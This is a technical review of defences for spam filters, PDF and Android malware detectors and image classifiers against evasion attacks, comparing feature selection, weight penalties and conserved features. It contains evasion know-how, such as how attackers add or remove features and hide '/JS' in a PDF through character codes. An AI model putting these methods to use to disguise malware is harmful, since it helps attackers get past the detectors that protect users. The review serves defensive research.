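Zhang and colleagues used the TREC 2007 collection, which has 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. They built a dictionary of more than 20,000 words from the first 5,000 emails and kept 500 by information gain, a measure of how much each word reduces uncertainty about the label. From the remaining emails they randomly drew 2,500 of each class and split these equally into training and test sets. They then compared ordinary forward selection with WAFS for subsets of 1 to 499 words, using a linear support vector machine, and repeated the whole procedure five times.

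In the test, the attacker had a slightly different task from the one that defines S. The attacker tried to make each spam email look as legitimate as possible while changing no more than a fixed number of words, set between 0 and 20. An attacker with perfect knowledge attacked the real classifier, while one with limited knowledge trained a substitute on 500 emails and attacked that. Making all the allowed changes made sense with a substitute, because the real classifier might still catch an email that barely passed it.

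The measure was the share of spam caught when the filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of legitimate emails. Without an attack, the two selection methods did not differ significantly. Under attack, WAFS caught significantly more spam in the reported tests with 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, at both levels of attacker knowledge. It also forced the attacker to change more words on average at every subset size.

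But the advantage did not last as the attacker was allowed to change more words. With up to 20 changes, even an attacker who had only a substitute for the filter could evade the real one almost every time. WAFS made evasion harder but did not prevent it. Whether that is useful depends on how many words a spammer can change before the email stops attracting buyers, which the experiment did not measure.

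An attacker with perfect knowledge is a fair test of this defence, because selection produces an ordinary linear classifier with a known list of words, and anyone who has its weights knows everything that matters about it. The limited-knowledge attacker was also fairly well informed, since Zhang and colleagues assumed it knew which words the selector had kept. A spammer who had to guess them would presumably do worse.

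However, the simulated attacker measured change the same way the selector did, counting each added or removed word as one. Zhang and colleagues did not test WAFS against an attacker with Li and Vorobeychik's equivalence cost, so the advantage of WAFS could shrink when spammers can easily find synonyms or misspellings.

### The PDF experiment

PDF files are made of objects labelled with keywords, such as "/PageLayout" for an object that describes the format of a page. An attacker can easily add objects to a malicious file, but removing one may corrupt the file. Zhang and colleagues therefore allowed the simulated attacker to raise the count of a keyword but not lower it.

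They had 5,591 legitimate and 5,993 malicious files, and found 114 keywords in the first 1,000 files. Each feature was the number of times a keyword occurred, capped at 100. They ran ten trials, each with 500 files for training and 500 for testing. This time they used backward elimination and the RBF classifier, and reported results for 23, 46, 68 and 91 keywords. They let the attacker add up to 50 keywords to each file.

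WAFS again detected more malware under attack on average, with no significant loss of accuracy on unaltered files. But the results varied much more from trial to trial than in the spam experiment, and only a few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker had perfect knowledge. When the attacker had limited knowledge, WAFS was significantly better with 23, 46 and 68 keywords, except when the attacker could add at most about three. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller training sets and the nonlinear boundary caused the variation.

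The evidence for malware is therefore weakest against the best-informed attacker. On average, attack-aware selection did better, as in the spam experiment, but the ten trials varied too much to show how large the benefit is or to rule out that it is negligible for some subset sizes. In the spam experiment, the advantage was significant even when the attacker had perfect knowledge.

The keywords that WAFS kept make its advantage plausible. Most had higher counts in malicious files than in legitimate ones. An attacker who can only add keywords cannot reduce a count of ten to a legitimate count of one, but can easily raise a count that is too low. WAFS had no explicit rule to prefer keywords with higher malicious counts, but subsets containing them got a higher S because the simulated attacks were limited to the changes an attacker can make.

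*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection* (Zhang, Li and Ren, 2024) compares a new ensemble with other methods, including a support vector machine trained with WAFS. The WAFS classifier used half of the available features because the 2015 results had looked good at about that size. On PDF malware, it was clearly harder to evade than an ordinary support vector machine, and also harder than an ensemble whose members each used a random half of the features. But on the task of telling handwritten 2s from 6s, the three were about equally easy to evade.

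This may be because an attacker can change any pixel in either direction, while the PDF attacker can only add keywords. WAFS helps more when some features are much harder to exploit than others. The study did not test this explanation.

### Counting the cost

Choosing 100 words from 500 by forward selection means trying 500 candidates for the first word, 499 for the second, and so on down to 401 for the hundredth:

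500 + 499 + … + 401 = 45,050 subsets

Five-fold cross-validation trains a classifier five times on each subset, for a total of 225,250 trainings before any tuning. Zhang and colleagues used another five-fold cross-validation to choose among 21 settings of the classifier's regularisation. Repeating this for each of the 225,250 trainings would add 105 more each time, or over 23 million in all.

An ordinary wrapper has to do the same training, but WAFS also has to simulate attacks. Each training set in the spam experiment contained about 1,250 spam emails. If the method attacks each of them once for every subset, selecting 100 words takes about 56 million simulated attacks. Attacking a linear filter is quick because it mostly amounts to sorting the weights, but attacking a nonlinear classifier takes longer because the attack has to explore a curved boundary.

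The direction of the search also affects how many subsets must be tested. To keep 400 of 500 words, forward selection tests 120,200 subsets, while backward elimination tests 45,050 because it only has to drop 100 words. Zhang, Li and Ren mention backward elimination as a way to save time, but say that it does not solve the underlying problem.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra time may not matter much, because designers usually select features before deploying a classifier. This is reasonable for a filter that stays the same for a year, but less convincing for one that has to be retrained often as spammers adapt, unless the designer keeps the same features and updates only the weights.

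The computation required also limits what the attacker model can influence. Choosing 100 words from a dictionary of 20,000 would mean testing almost two million subsets. The spam experiment avoided this by first cutting the dictionary to 500 words, using a score that didn't account for attacks. Clean accuracy barely fell, but some of the discarded words might have been useful as backups, like "prize" in the earlier example. WAFS can handle many more words than SMA, but it also starts from a shortlist that has to be made separately.

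A substitute for S that takes less computation would help. Zhang and colleagues tried weight evenness, which measures how equally a linear classifier spreads its weight across features, but found that it had almost no correlation with how hard the classifier was to evade.

### Scoring features without attacking a classifier

Wu and Li (2018), in *Adversarial mRMR against Evasion Attacks*, built an attack-aware filter, which they call FAFS. It needs no classifier during selection. They started from a standard filter called mRMR, for minimum redundancy and maximum relevance. mRMR also adds one feature at a time, and gives each candidate Fᵢ the score

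I(Fᵢ; Y) − average of I(Fᵢ; Fⱼ) over the features Fⱼ already selected

I is mutual information and Y is the label. The first term raises the score of features that are informative about the label, and the second lowers it for features that repeat information in those already selected. 500 words form 124,750 pairs, and the filter needs to compute the mutual information of each pair only once.

On its own, mRMR discards the redundant features that make evasion harder. Suppose half of the training emails are spam, and "refund" and "prize" again occur in all of the spam and none of the legitimate mail. Each word carries 1 bit of information about the label and 1 bit about the other word. Once mRMR has selected "refund", it gives "prize" a score of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a word unrelated to either spam or "refund".

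Wu and Li added a measure of robustness to counter this. Liu and Ditzler (2021) explain in *Data poisoning against information-theoretic feature selection* that it is the distance between a malicious example and its nearest benign neighbours, with the number of neighbours set by the designer. Every spam email is one change away from a legitimate one if "refund" is the only feature, but two changes away if both words are used, which gives the designer a reason to select "prize" as well.

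This distance is much easier to compute than S, but it can be far from the change an attacker needs. A spam email only has to get past the classifier, not become identical to a legitimate email. In the filter where one word has a weight of 5 and the other five have weights of 0.2, removing the heavy word is enough, but the distance is 6 if the nearest legitimate emails contain none of the six words. The distance would also be 6 for the filter with equal weights, where the spammer has to remove four words, because it is computed without a trained classifier.

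Wu and Li compared FAFS with plain mRMR, an ordinary wrapper and WAFS on spam and PDF malware. They reported that FAFS performed better under attack, with comparable accuracy and less computing time. In these tests too, the attacker had perfect knowledge, including of the finished classifier. Wu and Li did not report tests with limited knowledge. Omitting the perfect-knowledge tests would have been worse, but we still don't know how FAFS would compare with WAFS against a spammer who has to work from substitute data.

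Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, save time in another way. They train one classifier on all the features and give each feature two marks. The importance mark is the feature's share of the total loss of accuracy when they shuffle the values of each feature in turn. The robustness mark is one minus the feature's share of the total change in accuracy when they instead add a little random noise to each feature. A feature's score is the sum of its two marks.

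The sum can give a useless feature the same score as the most important one, because any feature whose two shares are equal scores 1. A feature that accounts for 40 percent of the loss from shuffling and 40 percent of the change from noise scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and a feature that affects neither scores 0 + 1 = 1. Random noise also simulates an attacker poorly, since an attacker chooses the most damaging change.

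The full system by Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues trains many classifiers on feature subsets picked partly by this score, adds noise to the training data, and uses a random few of the classifiers for each decision. An attack that queried the system for labels succeeded 32 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent when they left out feature selection and 100 percent against a single support vector machine. They tested on 600 artificial examples with ten features, used a standard attack that they did not adapt to the defence, and did not compare their selector with WAFS.

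### Masking unstable neurons

In a neural network, the obvious features to select from are the values that the network computes. *Less is More* (Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues, 2021) treats each neuron in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, as a feature. An attack on an image tends to change some of these neurons' outputs, or activations, much more than others. If the network ignores the neurons that change most, the attack should have less effect.

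For each image, the method compares the activations with those for a reference version of the same image and sets to zero the 50 that differ most. The final layer classifies the image from the remaining activations.

The best possible reference is the original image before the attack. With it, the network correctly classified 81.6 percent of attacked images on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A network given ordinary adversarial training, in which it learns from attacked images, managed 47.3 percent. But a defender who had the original image would not need to classify the altered one. The result shows that stable activations contain enough information for good accuracy, but it is little evidence of whether a defender can find them.

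Ozfatura and colleagues then built a reference from the received image alone. They altered its pixels slightly, within the same limit as the attacker, to reduce the total activation in the layer. They reasoned that attacks tend to activate neurons that should be inactive, so reducing activation may undo some of the attack's effect. With this reference, accuracy under attack was 63.4 percent, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84.7 to 82.2 percent.

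The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. Accuracy under attack was 28.6 percent, compared with 23.9 percent for ordinary adversarial training. The results also depended on label smoothing, a training setting that keeps the network's predictions from becoming too confident. With half as much smoothing, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 55.6 percent.

Masking had to be applied during training as well as when the network was used. When Ozfatura and colleagues applied the mask based on the original image to a network trained without masking, accuracy under attack fell from 47.3 percent to 39.3 percent. They suggest that such a network depends on some of the unstable activations to classify attacked images.

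All of these figures come from projected gradient descent, a standard attack that changes the pixels in many small steps. Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 40 lowered the best CIFAR-10 result only from 63.4 to 62.9 percent, but more steps do not make an attacker better informed. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) distinguishes oblivious attacks, which aim only to fool the main classifier, from adaptive ones, which also account for a second model meant to detect altered inputs. Against masking, an adaptive attacker would look for an image that still fools the network after the defender has built the reference and removed the 50 neurons.

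Ozfatura and colleagues report no attack designed to manipulate the masking step, and do not say whether their standard attack took that step into account. This matters more than it does for WAFS, because WAFS fixes its list of features before any attack, while the masking method chooses neurons by examining the image the attacker sent. An attacker who knows the procedure can try to alter the image so that the misleading neurons look stable and the useful ones get masked.

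## Few strong features or many weak ones

WAFS fixes the number of features in advance and searches for the best subset of that size. A linear classifier can also make this choice during training, through the penalty on its weights, but researchers disagree about which penalty is safest against a spammer who changes only a few words. *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* (Wang, Liu and Chawla, 2014) recommended the l1 penalty, which tends to leave a few features with large weights and set the rest to zero. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) recommended penalising the largest weight, which makes the classifier rely a little on many features. The two recommendations look incompatible, especially since the 2017 paper took its distinction between kinds of attacker from the 2014 paper.

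### An attacker who deletes features

The argument for spreading the weight is older than both papers. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) set up a game in which the defender chooses the weights and the attacker then deletes up to K features from each input by setting them to zero. Feature j contributes wⱼxⱼ to a spam email's score, so the attacker deletes the K features with the largest contributions.

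Suppose a filter flags emails that score above 4, and four words contribute 3, 1, 1 and 1 to an email's score, for a total of 6. Deleting the first word lowers the score to 3, so the filter misses the email. If each word contributed 1.5 instead, the total would still be 6, but deleting any one word would leave 4.5, and the filter would still catch the email.

Globerson and Roweis's method, FDROP, looks for weights that work well after the deletions. It minimises

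½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y w·x + s)

The sum is over all training examples, and y is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one. The term s is the sum of the K largest values of y wⱼxⱼ in that example, which is the most that K deletions can take away. Without s, this is an ordinary support vector machine. Finding s is a linear optimisation problem inside the main one, so Globerson and Roweis could replace it with an equivalent set of linear constraints and solve everything as one quadratic program. They considered this feasible for roughly a thousand examples with a thousand features each.

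The game is too mild as a model of spam in that the attacker can delete words but cannot add innocent ones. It is also too harsh in letting the attacker delete words from legitimate emails, whose senders have no reason to disguise them.

FDROP can also rank features by how often its attacker deletes them, since the classifier depends most on the features deleted most often. In early trials, Globerson and Roweis found that selecting features this way worked about as well as information gain. However, the attacker chooses different features for each input, while a selector normally chooses one set for all inputs. Globerson and Roweis also considered an attacker who deletes the same K features from every input, but they could solve this only by trying every combination, which is impractical unless K is very small.

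In their tests, FDROP lost less accuracy than a standard support vector machine as features were deleted from images of handwritten digits. On a public spam collection, it made fewer errors even with no features deleted. But these tests deleted features at random, so they measure resistance to missing data more than resistance to an attacker. They also used held-out data with the same number of deletions as the test data to choose K. The best K for telling 4s from 7s with 50 pixels missing was only 25, because random deletions do less damage than chosen ones.

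Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, tested a deliberate attacker who deletes the most valuable features first. Their methods cap the size of every weight, and they wrote that sparsity makes a classifier more vulnerable to this kind of attack. In one illustration, each example had 20 ordinary features and two extra ones that were copies of the correct label. A standard support vector machine relied almost entirely on the copies. When Dekel and Shamir removed both, its error rate rose to 47.7 percent, close to guessing, while their own classifier's was 22 percent. The lowest possible rate was about 20 percent, because they had flipped one label in five. They had specified in advance, for their own method, that the two copies were especially valuable, so the comparison shows how much a correct warning helps.

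### How far an input is from the boundary

Counting deletions works when the attacker deletes words, but other attackers measure their changes differently. Let s be the score f(x) of a malicious input. The attacker has to lower the score by s to evade the classifier.

An attacker who wants to minimize the total change, measured by the l1 norm, does best by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight, where each unit of change has the most effect. A total change of c lowers the score by at most c times that weight, ‖w‖∞, so the smallest successful change is s / ‖w‖∞.

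Now suppose the attacker wants to keep the l-infinity norm of the change small, meaning the largest change to any single feature. Once one feature has changed by ε, changing the others by ε doesn't increase this norm. Moving every feature by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the smallest successful change is s / ‖w‖₁.

Both results follow from one formula:

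distance to the boundary = f(x) / ‖w‖\*

Here ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, the largest drop in score that a change of size 1 can cause. The l1 and l-infinity norms are each other's duals, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by ten doesn't change the distance, because the score and the norm both grow tenfold.

For an input with a score of 2, the formula gives these distances for two sets of weights:

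| What the attacker keeps small | Weights (1, 1, 1, 1) | Weights (2, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Total change (l1) | 2 / 1 = 2 | 2 / 2 = 1 |
| Euclidean distance (l2) | 2 / 2 = 1 | 2 / 2 = 1 |
| Largest single change (l-infinity) | 2 / 4 = 0.5 | 2 / 2 = 1 |

The even weights are twice as safe against the first attacker, equally safe against an attacker who minimises Euclidean distance, and half as safe against the last.

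The formula assumes that features can take any value. A spammer can remove a given word only once, so for words s / ‖w‖∞ is a lower limit on the number of changes. In the earlier filter with six equal weights, the full spam email is 3.5 above the threshold and the largest weight is 1, so the spammer needs at least four changes (3.5 rounded up). In the filter with one weight of 5, the limit is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7, and removing the word with that weight is enough.

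Small changes to every feature are more plausible for images. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by at most 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, lowered its accuracy from 98.2 percent to zero. Their defence makes the image sparse, not the weights. It represents the image as a sum of simple patterns, keeps the strongest 2 percent and discards the rest, which removes most of the attacker's changes. Across the digit pairs they tested, this limited the loss of accuracy to about 1 percent when the attacker ignored the defence and about 4 percent when the attacker took it into account.

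### Matching the penalty to the attacker

The distance formula describes a classifier that has already been trained. To connect it to training, Demontis and colleagues used a theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor. Suppose an adversary may shift the training examples before the classifier learns from them, as long as the sizes of all the shifts add up to no more than c. Under mild conditions, minimising the hinge loss after the worst possible shifts is the same as minimising

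c‖w‖\* + the ordinary hinge loss

where ‖w‖\* is again the dual of the norm that measures the shifts. The adversary can spend the whole budget on one example that already has a positive loss. Its score then moves by up to c‖w‖\* in the wrong direction, and its loss rises by the same amount. The theorem requires that no classifier separates the training data perfectly, which ensures that such an example exists.

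If the attacker minimises total change, the penalty should therefore be on the largest weight. The l1 penalty is the right one for an attacker who can change every feature slightly. The theorem fits spam imperfectly, because its adversary shares one budget across the whole training set and also alters legitimate emails, whereas a spammer has a separate budget for each email and alters only spam. The theorem gives a reason to choose one penalty over another, but does not guarantee that any particular email is hard to disguise.

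Wang, Liu and Chawla recommended the l1 penalty for what seems to be the opposite case. They observed that earlier games allowed a dense feature attack, in which the attacker could change every feature, and penalized the attack in proportion to its size. They argued that because a spammer also wants the email to keep looking like spam to its readers, the result is a sparse feature attack, which changes only a few features. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2015) described one of their demonstrations, in which adding a single pixel made a standard support vector machine misclassify a 7 as a 9. That classifier uses a squared l2 penalty, so the demonstration shows that sparse attacks can work, but not that an l1 penalty would stop them. *Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2018) repeated the recommendation.

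The attacker in Demontis and colleagues' model knows the classifier completely and lowers the malicious input's score as far as possible while keeping the l1 distance from the original within a fixed limit. The l1 penalty fares no better if the attacker instead has no fixed limit but makes only changes that lower the score by more than p points per unit. The attacker then changes only features with weights larger than p and does nothing once every weight is below p, so the largest weight still decides the outcome.

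A more likely explanation is how the classifier is trained. Demontis and colleagues trained on unaltered data, so the penalty was the classifier's only protection. Yin and colleagues treat the problem as a game between classifier and attacker, which allows the training loss to include the attacker's response. When it does, an l1 penalty need not produce a few strong features. SMA also has an l1 penalty, yet it kept more words as its attacker grew stronger. In such a method, the l1 penalty may mainly remove features that help neither accuracy nor security.

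The recommendations could also differ because some features are harder to change than others. If the attacker cannot change the first feature, they cannot evade a classifier with weights (2, 0, 0, 0), but they can evade one with weights (1, 1, 1, 1). An l1 penalty would help here if it happened to remove the features that the attacker can change, but the penalty does not depend on which features those are.

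The advice to limit the largest weight is better supported when the designer trains on unaltered data and the attacker can change any feature equally easily. It follows from the distance formula, and Demontis and colleagues tested it directly against an l1-penalised classifier.

### The octagonal penalty

A penalty on the largest weight has a practical drawback, because it gives the classifier no reason to set any weight to zero. A phone or a busy mail server may not be able to measure and store that many features. Demontis and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise:

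(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞

They called it the octagonal penalty because, with two features, the weights that receive the same penalty form an octagon. The constant ρ lies between 0 and 1. For the weights (1, 1, 1, 1), the penalty is 4(1 − ρ) + ρ = 4 − 3ρ. For (2, 0, 0, 0), it is 2 for any ρ. The penalty is therefore lower for the single strong feature when ρ is below two thirds, and lower for the even weights when ρ is above two thirds.

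They compared five support vector machines that differed only in their penalties: squared l2, l1, l-infinity, the elastic net's mix of l1 and squared l2, and the octagonal penalty. The spam data came from the TREC 2007 collection, with 200 words selected by information gain as features. The PDF data had the same 114 keywords as Zhang and colleagues used. In each of five trials, they trained on 500 examples and tested on another 500. They chose each classifier's settings using a score that rose with accuracy, the evenness of the weights, and the number of zero weights.

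On both tasks, the l-infinity classifier's performance fell most slowly as the attacker changed more features. The octagonal classifier was reasonably secure with far fewer nonzero weights, and on the PDF data it was harder to evade than the standard support vector machine. Demontis and colleagues also attacked an image of a handwritten 9 to make it look like an 8. The l-infinity and octagonal classifiers resisted best when they limited the total change, and the standard and elastic-net classifiers did when they limited the Euclidean distance. The dual norms predict this pattern, although a single image only illustrates it.

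These attacks changed feature values directly, and the attacker always had perfect knowledge. Demontis and colleagues left the effect of sparsity under poisoning to later work.

### An Android malware detector with bounded weights

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to Drebin, a malware detector that runs on Android phones. Drebin inspects an app without running it and records which items on a long list it contains, such as a permission to send text messages, a call to a sensitive system function or a particular web address. A linear support vector machine then classifies the app.

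Their version, Sec-SVM, keeps Drebin's loss function and squared l2 penalty but requires every weight to stay between a lower and an upper bound. Training resets any weight that passes a bound to that bound. When an attacker changes K binary features, the average drop in score per change is at most the average of the K largest absolute weights, which is at most the largest of them. The bounds therefore limit how much each change can lower the score.

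Demontis and colleagues chose the bounds by simulating attacks on held-out data. They scored each setting by adding its detection rate without an attack to 0.01 times its average detection rate under attack. Because the multiplier was so small, security mostly affected the choice between settings that were almost equally accurate, so accounting for it reduced ordinary detection only slightly.

The data consisted of 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones, which together had more than a million features. Demontis and colleagues kept the 10,000 features whose frequency differed most between the two classes, using the same kind of score as in the "refund" example. Dropping the rest hardly affected Drebin's accuracy. They trained on 30,000 apps and averaged the results over ten runs.

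Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the standard classifier when both wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless apps. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge, the standard classifier's detection rate fell to 60 percent after two features were changed, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, though the ratio of these two figures is 7.5. The largest absolute weight averaged 2.5 in the standard classifier and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

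They also tested a simpler way to even out the weights, averaging 50 support vector machines that were each trained on a random half of the features. The averaged classifier's largest weight was about 1, and without an attack it detected more than 96 percent of malware, the best result of the classifiers they compared. However, Sec-SVM was much harder to evade.

The bounds also affected which features the attacker changed. Against the standard classifier, the most useful changes were mostly additions, such as requesting a permission that malware rarely requests. Sec-SVM's settings allowed larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of a harmless app, so additions achieved little and the attacker mostly had to remove features. Removing features from an Android app is harder than adding them, because an app that loses a permission may stop working, and a mistake in hiding a system call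 can make Android shut the app down. The number of changed features therefore probably understates the work Sec-SVM creates for an attacker.

An attacker who can make enough changes will still succeed. In another test, Demontis and colleagues altered malware to match the feature frequencies of harmless apps. After many changes, the two kinds of app had nearly identical features, and no choice of weights could separate them. They simulated the attacks on the features, except in one test that used a commercial tool to disguise the apps' code. That tool did not target Drebin, and detection stayed at 90 percent or higher.

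### Measuring how even the weights are

The weight evenness that Zhang and colleagues tried as a substitute for simulated attacks has a formula from earlier work:

E = 2 / (d − 1) × (d − Σ Wₖ)

Here d is the number of features, Wₖ is the share of the total absolute weight in the k largest weights, and the sum runs from k = 1 to d. E is 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when only one is nonzero. The filter with one weight of 5 and five of 0.2 has an evenness of 0.2. Demontis and colleagues used a simpler measure in their comparison of penalties, ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞), which also gives 1 for equal weights and 0.2 for this filter.

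Zhang and colleagues compared 200 linear classifiers, each trained on 200 examples, and found a near-zero Pearson correlation (a measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line) between the evenness of a classifier's weights and how hard it is to evade. They suggest that evenness fails as a predictor because it depends only on the weights, not on the data.

Evenness compares the largest weight with the other weights, but the distance formula shows that security against an attacker who minimises total change depends on the largest weight compared with the input's score. In the filter with six equal weights, a spammer has to remove four words when the threshold is 2.5 but only two when it is 4.5, although the evenness is 1 in both cases.

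The test is strong evidence against using evenness as a shortcut in feature selection, but weaker evidence against limiting the largest weight. Classifiers trained by the same method on different samples may all have similar evenness. If so, differences in their scores would largely determine which ones are hardest to evade. Sec-SVM changes the weights far more than resampling is likely to. Its training also penalises low scores on malware, so it cannot satisfy the bounds just by shrinking every weight and score together. For linear filters, the shortcut would save little time because simulated attacks on them are quick.

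Measuring evenness also means treating all changes as equally possible. On the PDF data, the octagonal classifier had less even weights than the standard support vector machine but was harder to evade, because the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Such an attacker can exploit only negative weights, so the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the size of the largest negative weight, and the classifier can safely put large positive weights on a few keywords typical of malware. Sec-SVM can account for such differences because each feature can have its own bounds, although Demontis and colleagues used the same lower and upper bounds for every feature in their experiments.

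## Keeping features the attacker cannot change

Sec-SVM lets a designer set separate bounds for each feature's weight, but the designer must first work out which features deserve the most trust. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) does this for malicious PDF files by removing parts of each file and checking whether the malware still works. The paper calls a feature conserved if an attacker cannot change it on its own without breaking the malicious function.

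### From feature values to a working file

Most of the attacks described so far change feature values directly, but a malware writer has to change the file itself. Adding an object to a PDF also makes the file larger, for example, so an attacker cannot add one while reducing the file size. The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether the malware will still work. Tong and colleagues point out that deleting a single JavaScript tag may disable the malware, while inserting many instructions that do nothing leaves it working.

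*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a study of intrusion detection in industrial networks, summarises four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set for attacks on real objects. The attacker must be able to make the change, the object must keep its function, the change must survive any preprocessing, and the altered object must look plausible. These conditions help explain why attacks on feature values succeed more often than attacks on real objects would.

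However, impossible feature values do not always distort a test. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) attacked intrusion detectors by altering records of network flows, which each summarise one exchange between two computers. Most altered records broke arithmetic rules, such as that bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. When Zaro recomputed the dependent values after every step of the attack, the worst detection rates at realistic budgets changed by less than four percentage points. Even the recomputed records may be impossible to produce with any sequence of packets.

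A designer must therefore check, for each kind of input, whether attacks on feature values approximate attacks on real objects well enough. Tong and colleagues call attacks on real objects "realizable attacks" and used them to test four PDF detectors.

### Breaking malware to find conserved features

They began with SL2013, a detector that records which of 6,087 structural paths occur in a PDF. A structural path is the chain of references that leads from the root of the file to one of its objects. "/OpenAction/JS", for example, leads to a script that runs when someone opens the file. To find the conserved paths, they did the following:

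1. Delete one object from a malicious PDF, rebuild the file and open it in a sandbox, an isolated system that watches for malicious behaviour. If the malware still works, the object's path is not conserved.
2. For each path that remains, replace its object with one from a harmless PDF and run the file again. If the malware still works, the path is not conserved.
3. Combine the results for all the files. Drop a path, and any paths that depend on it, if the number of files that can do without it is at least three times the number that need it.

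Under the last rule, a path that ten files need stays on the list as long as fewer than 30 others can do without it. A "conserved" feature may therefore be dispensable in almost three quarters of the malicious files that contain it. Tong and colleagues chose this lenient rule because they preferred to keep any feature that a substantial share of malware needs.

The procedure left 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features. Hidost, a later version of SL2013, merges paths with similar meanings into 961 features, and 7 of them are conserved. The third detector, PDFRate, uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata, such as how often certain keywords occur. Tong and colleagues made a version that records each feature as 0 if its value is zero and 1 otherwise. They deleted the objects behind the conserved paths to see which PDFRate features changed from 1 to 0, and ended up with 4 conserved features.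 Half of the conserved features for SL2013 and PDFRate involve JavaScript. Others, such as "/Pages", belong to the structure that the document needs to work.

The method does not cover features with a range of values, such as file size, because it is less clear what it would mean for such a feature to be conserved.

### Why an l1 penalty misses them

Harmless PDFs have pages too, so the keyword "/Pages" is weak evidence that a file is malicious. A missing author name can be stronger evidence, because malware writers often leave it blank, but they can easily add one. An l1 penalty keeps the features that best separate past examples, whether or not an attacker can change them.

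Tong and colleagues strengthened the penalty on a linear support vector machine until it kept only eight SL2013 features. Three of these were conserved, and the classifier resisted attack poorly. In the same test, the method kept three of Hidost's seven conserved features and one of PDFRate's four. To include all the conserved features, they had to weaken the penalty until the classifier kept 510 features for SL2013, 154 for Hidost and 83 for PDFRate.

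Statistical selection can do better when it uses some knowledge of the file format, as WAFS did in the earlier PDF experiment by assuming that attackers could add keywords but not remove them. But that rule treated every keyword alike, while the sandbox tests identify which objects the malware needs.

### Using conserved features alone

Tong and colleagues tested the detectors mainly with an existing attack program, EvadeML. It inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF, runs each version through a sandbox and the detector, and builds on the most promising ones for up to 20 generations. They define evasion robustness as the share of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML cannot get past the detector. The original SL2013 scored 16 percent.

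A classifier trained on only the eight conserved features scored 100 percent against EvadeML, but it was much worse at ordinary detection. When it wrongly flagged 4 percent of harmless files, it detected 89 percent of undisguised malware. A classifier that only checked for JavaScript was also robust to EvadeML, and it detected 86 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Searching for conserved features therefore improved detection by only three percentage points over a rule that any PDF expert could have suggested.

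### Holding them fixed in the simulated attack

Conserved features were more useful for limiting the simulated attacker during training. Tong and colleagues retrained each detector on successful attacks, as in RAD. They compared EvadeML's attacks on real files, attacks that could change any feature value, and attacks that could change any feature value except the conserved ones. The retrained detectors still used all their features.

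The table gives evasion robustness against EvadeML:

| Detector | Original | Retrained with EvadeML | Retrained with any feature changes | Retrained with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical values | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |
| PDFRate, zero or nonzero | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

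Unrestricted feature changes were a poor substitute for real attacks on SL2013 and Hidost, but holding a handful of features constant removed most or all of the shortfall. PDFRate did not need this correction, so Vorobeychik's criticism of models that alter features directly applies to only some PDF detectors. Reducing PDFRate's values to zero or nonzero raised its robustness from 2 to 100 percent without retraining, which matches the largest gain from retraining on any detector.

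Keeping the conserved features fixed also improved ordinary detection compared with unrestricted retraining, especially at low false-alarm rates. A likely reason is that an unrestricted simulated attacker can delete the features that represent the malicious script. The resulting feature values may describe a harmless file, but retraining labels them malicious, so the detector learns to flag harmless files. If the script's features are fixed, the simulated attacker cannot produce such examples.

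Tong and colleagues also tried fixing only the conserved features that involve JavaScript, which an expert would probably think of first. SL2013's robustness rose to 100 percent, higher than with the full list, but Hidost's was only 53 percent, lower than with no features fixed. They say it is still unclear how much small differences in the list matter.

### When attackers find a way around them

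Sandbox tests show which objects a file needs as it stands, but not whether an attacker could hide those objects or move them elsewhere. In a reverse mimicry attack, the attacker inserts malicious code into a harmless PDF. A test of this attack used 376 such files, with JavaScript in places that SL2013 and Hidost do not record. Classifiers that used only conserved features missed a considerable share of them. The version of Hidost that used all its features, retrained with the conserved ones fixed, was nearly 20 percentage points more robust.

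Tong and colleagues then designed an attack against PDFRate's conserved features. The PDF format allows character codes in names, so "/JS" can be written as "/#4a#53". PDF software reads both, but the program that extracted PDFRate's features did not recognise the coded version. The classifier that used only conserved features caught none of the altered files, while the one that used all 135 features, retrained with the conserved ones fixed, caught 98 percent.

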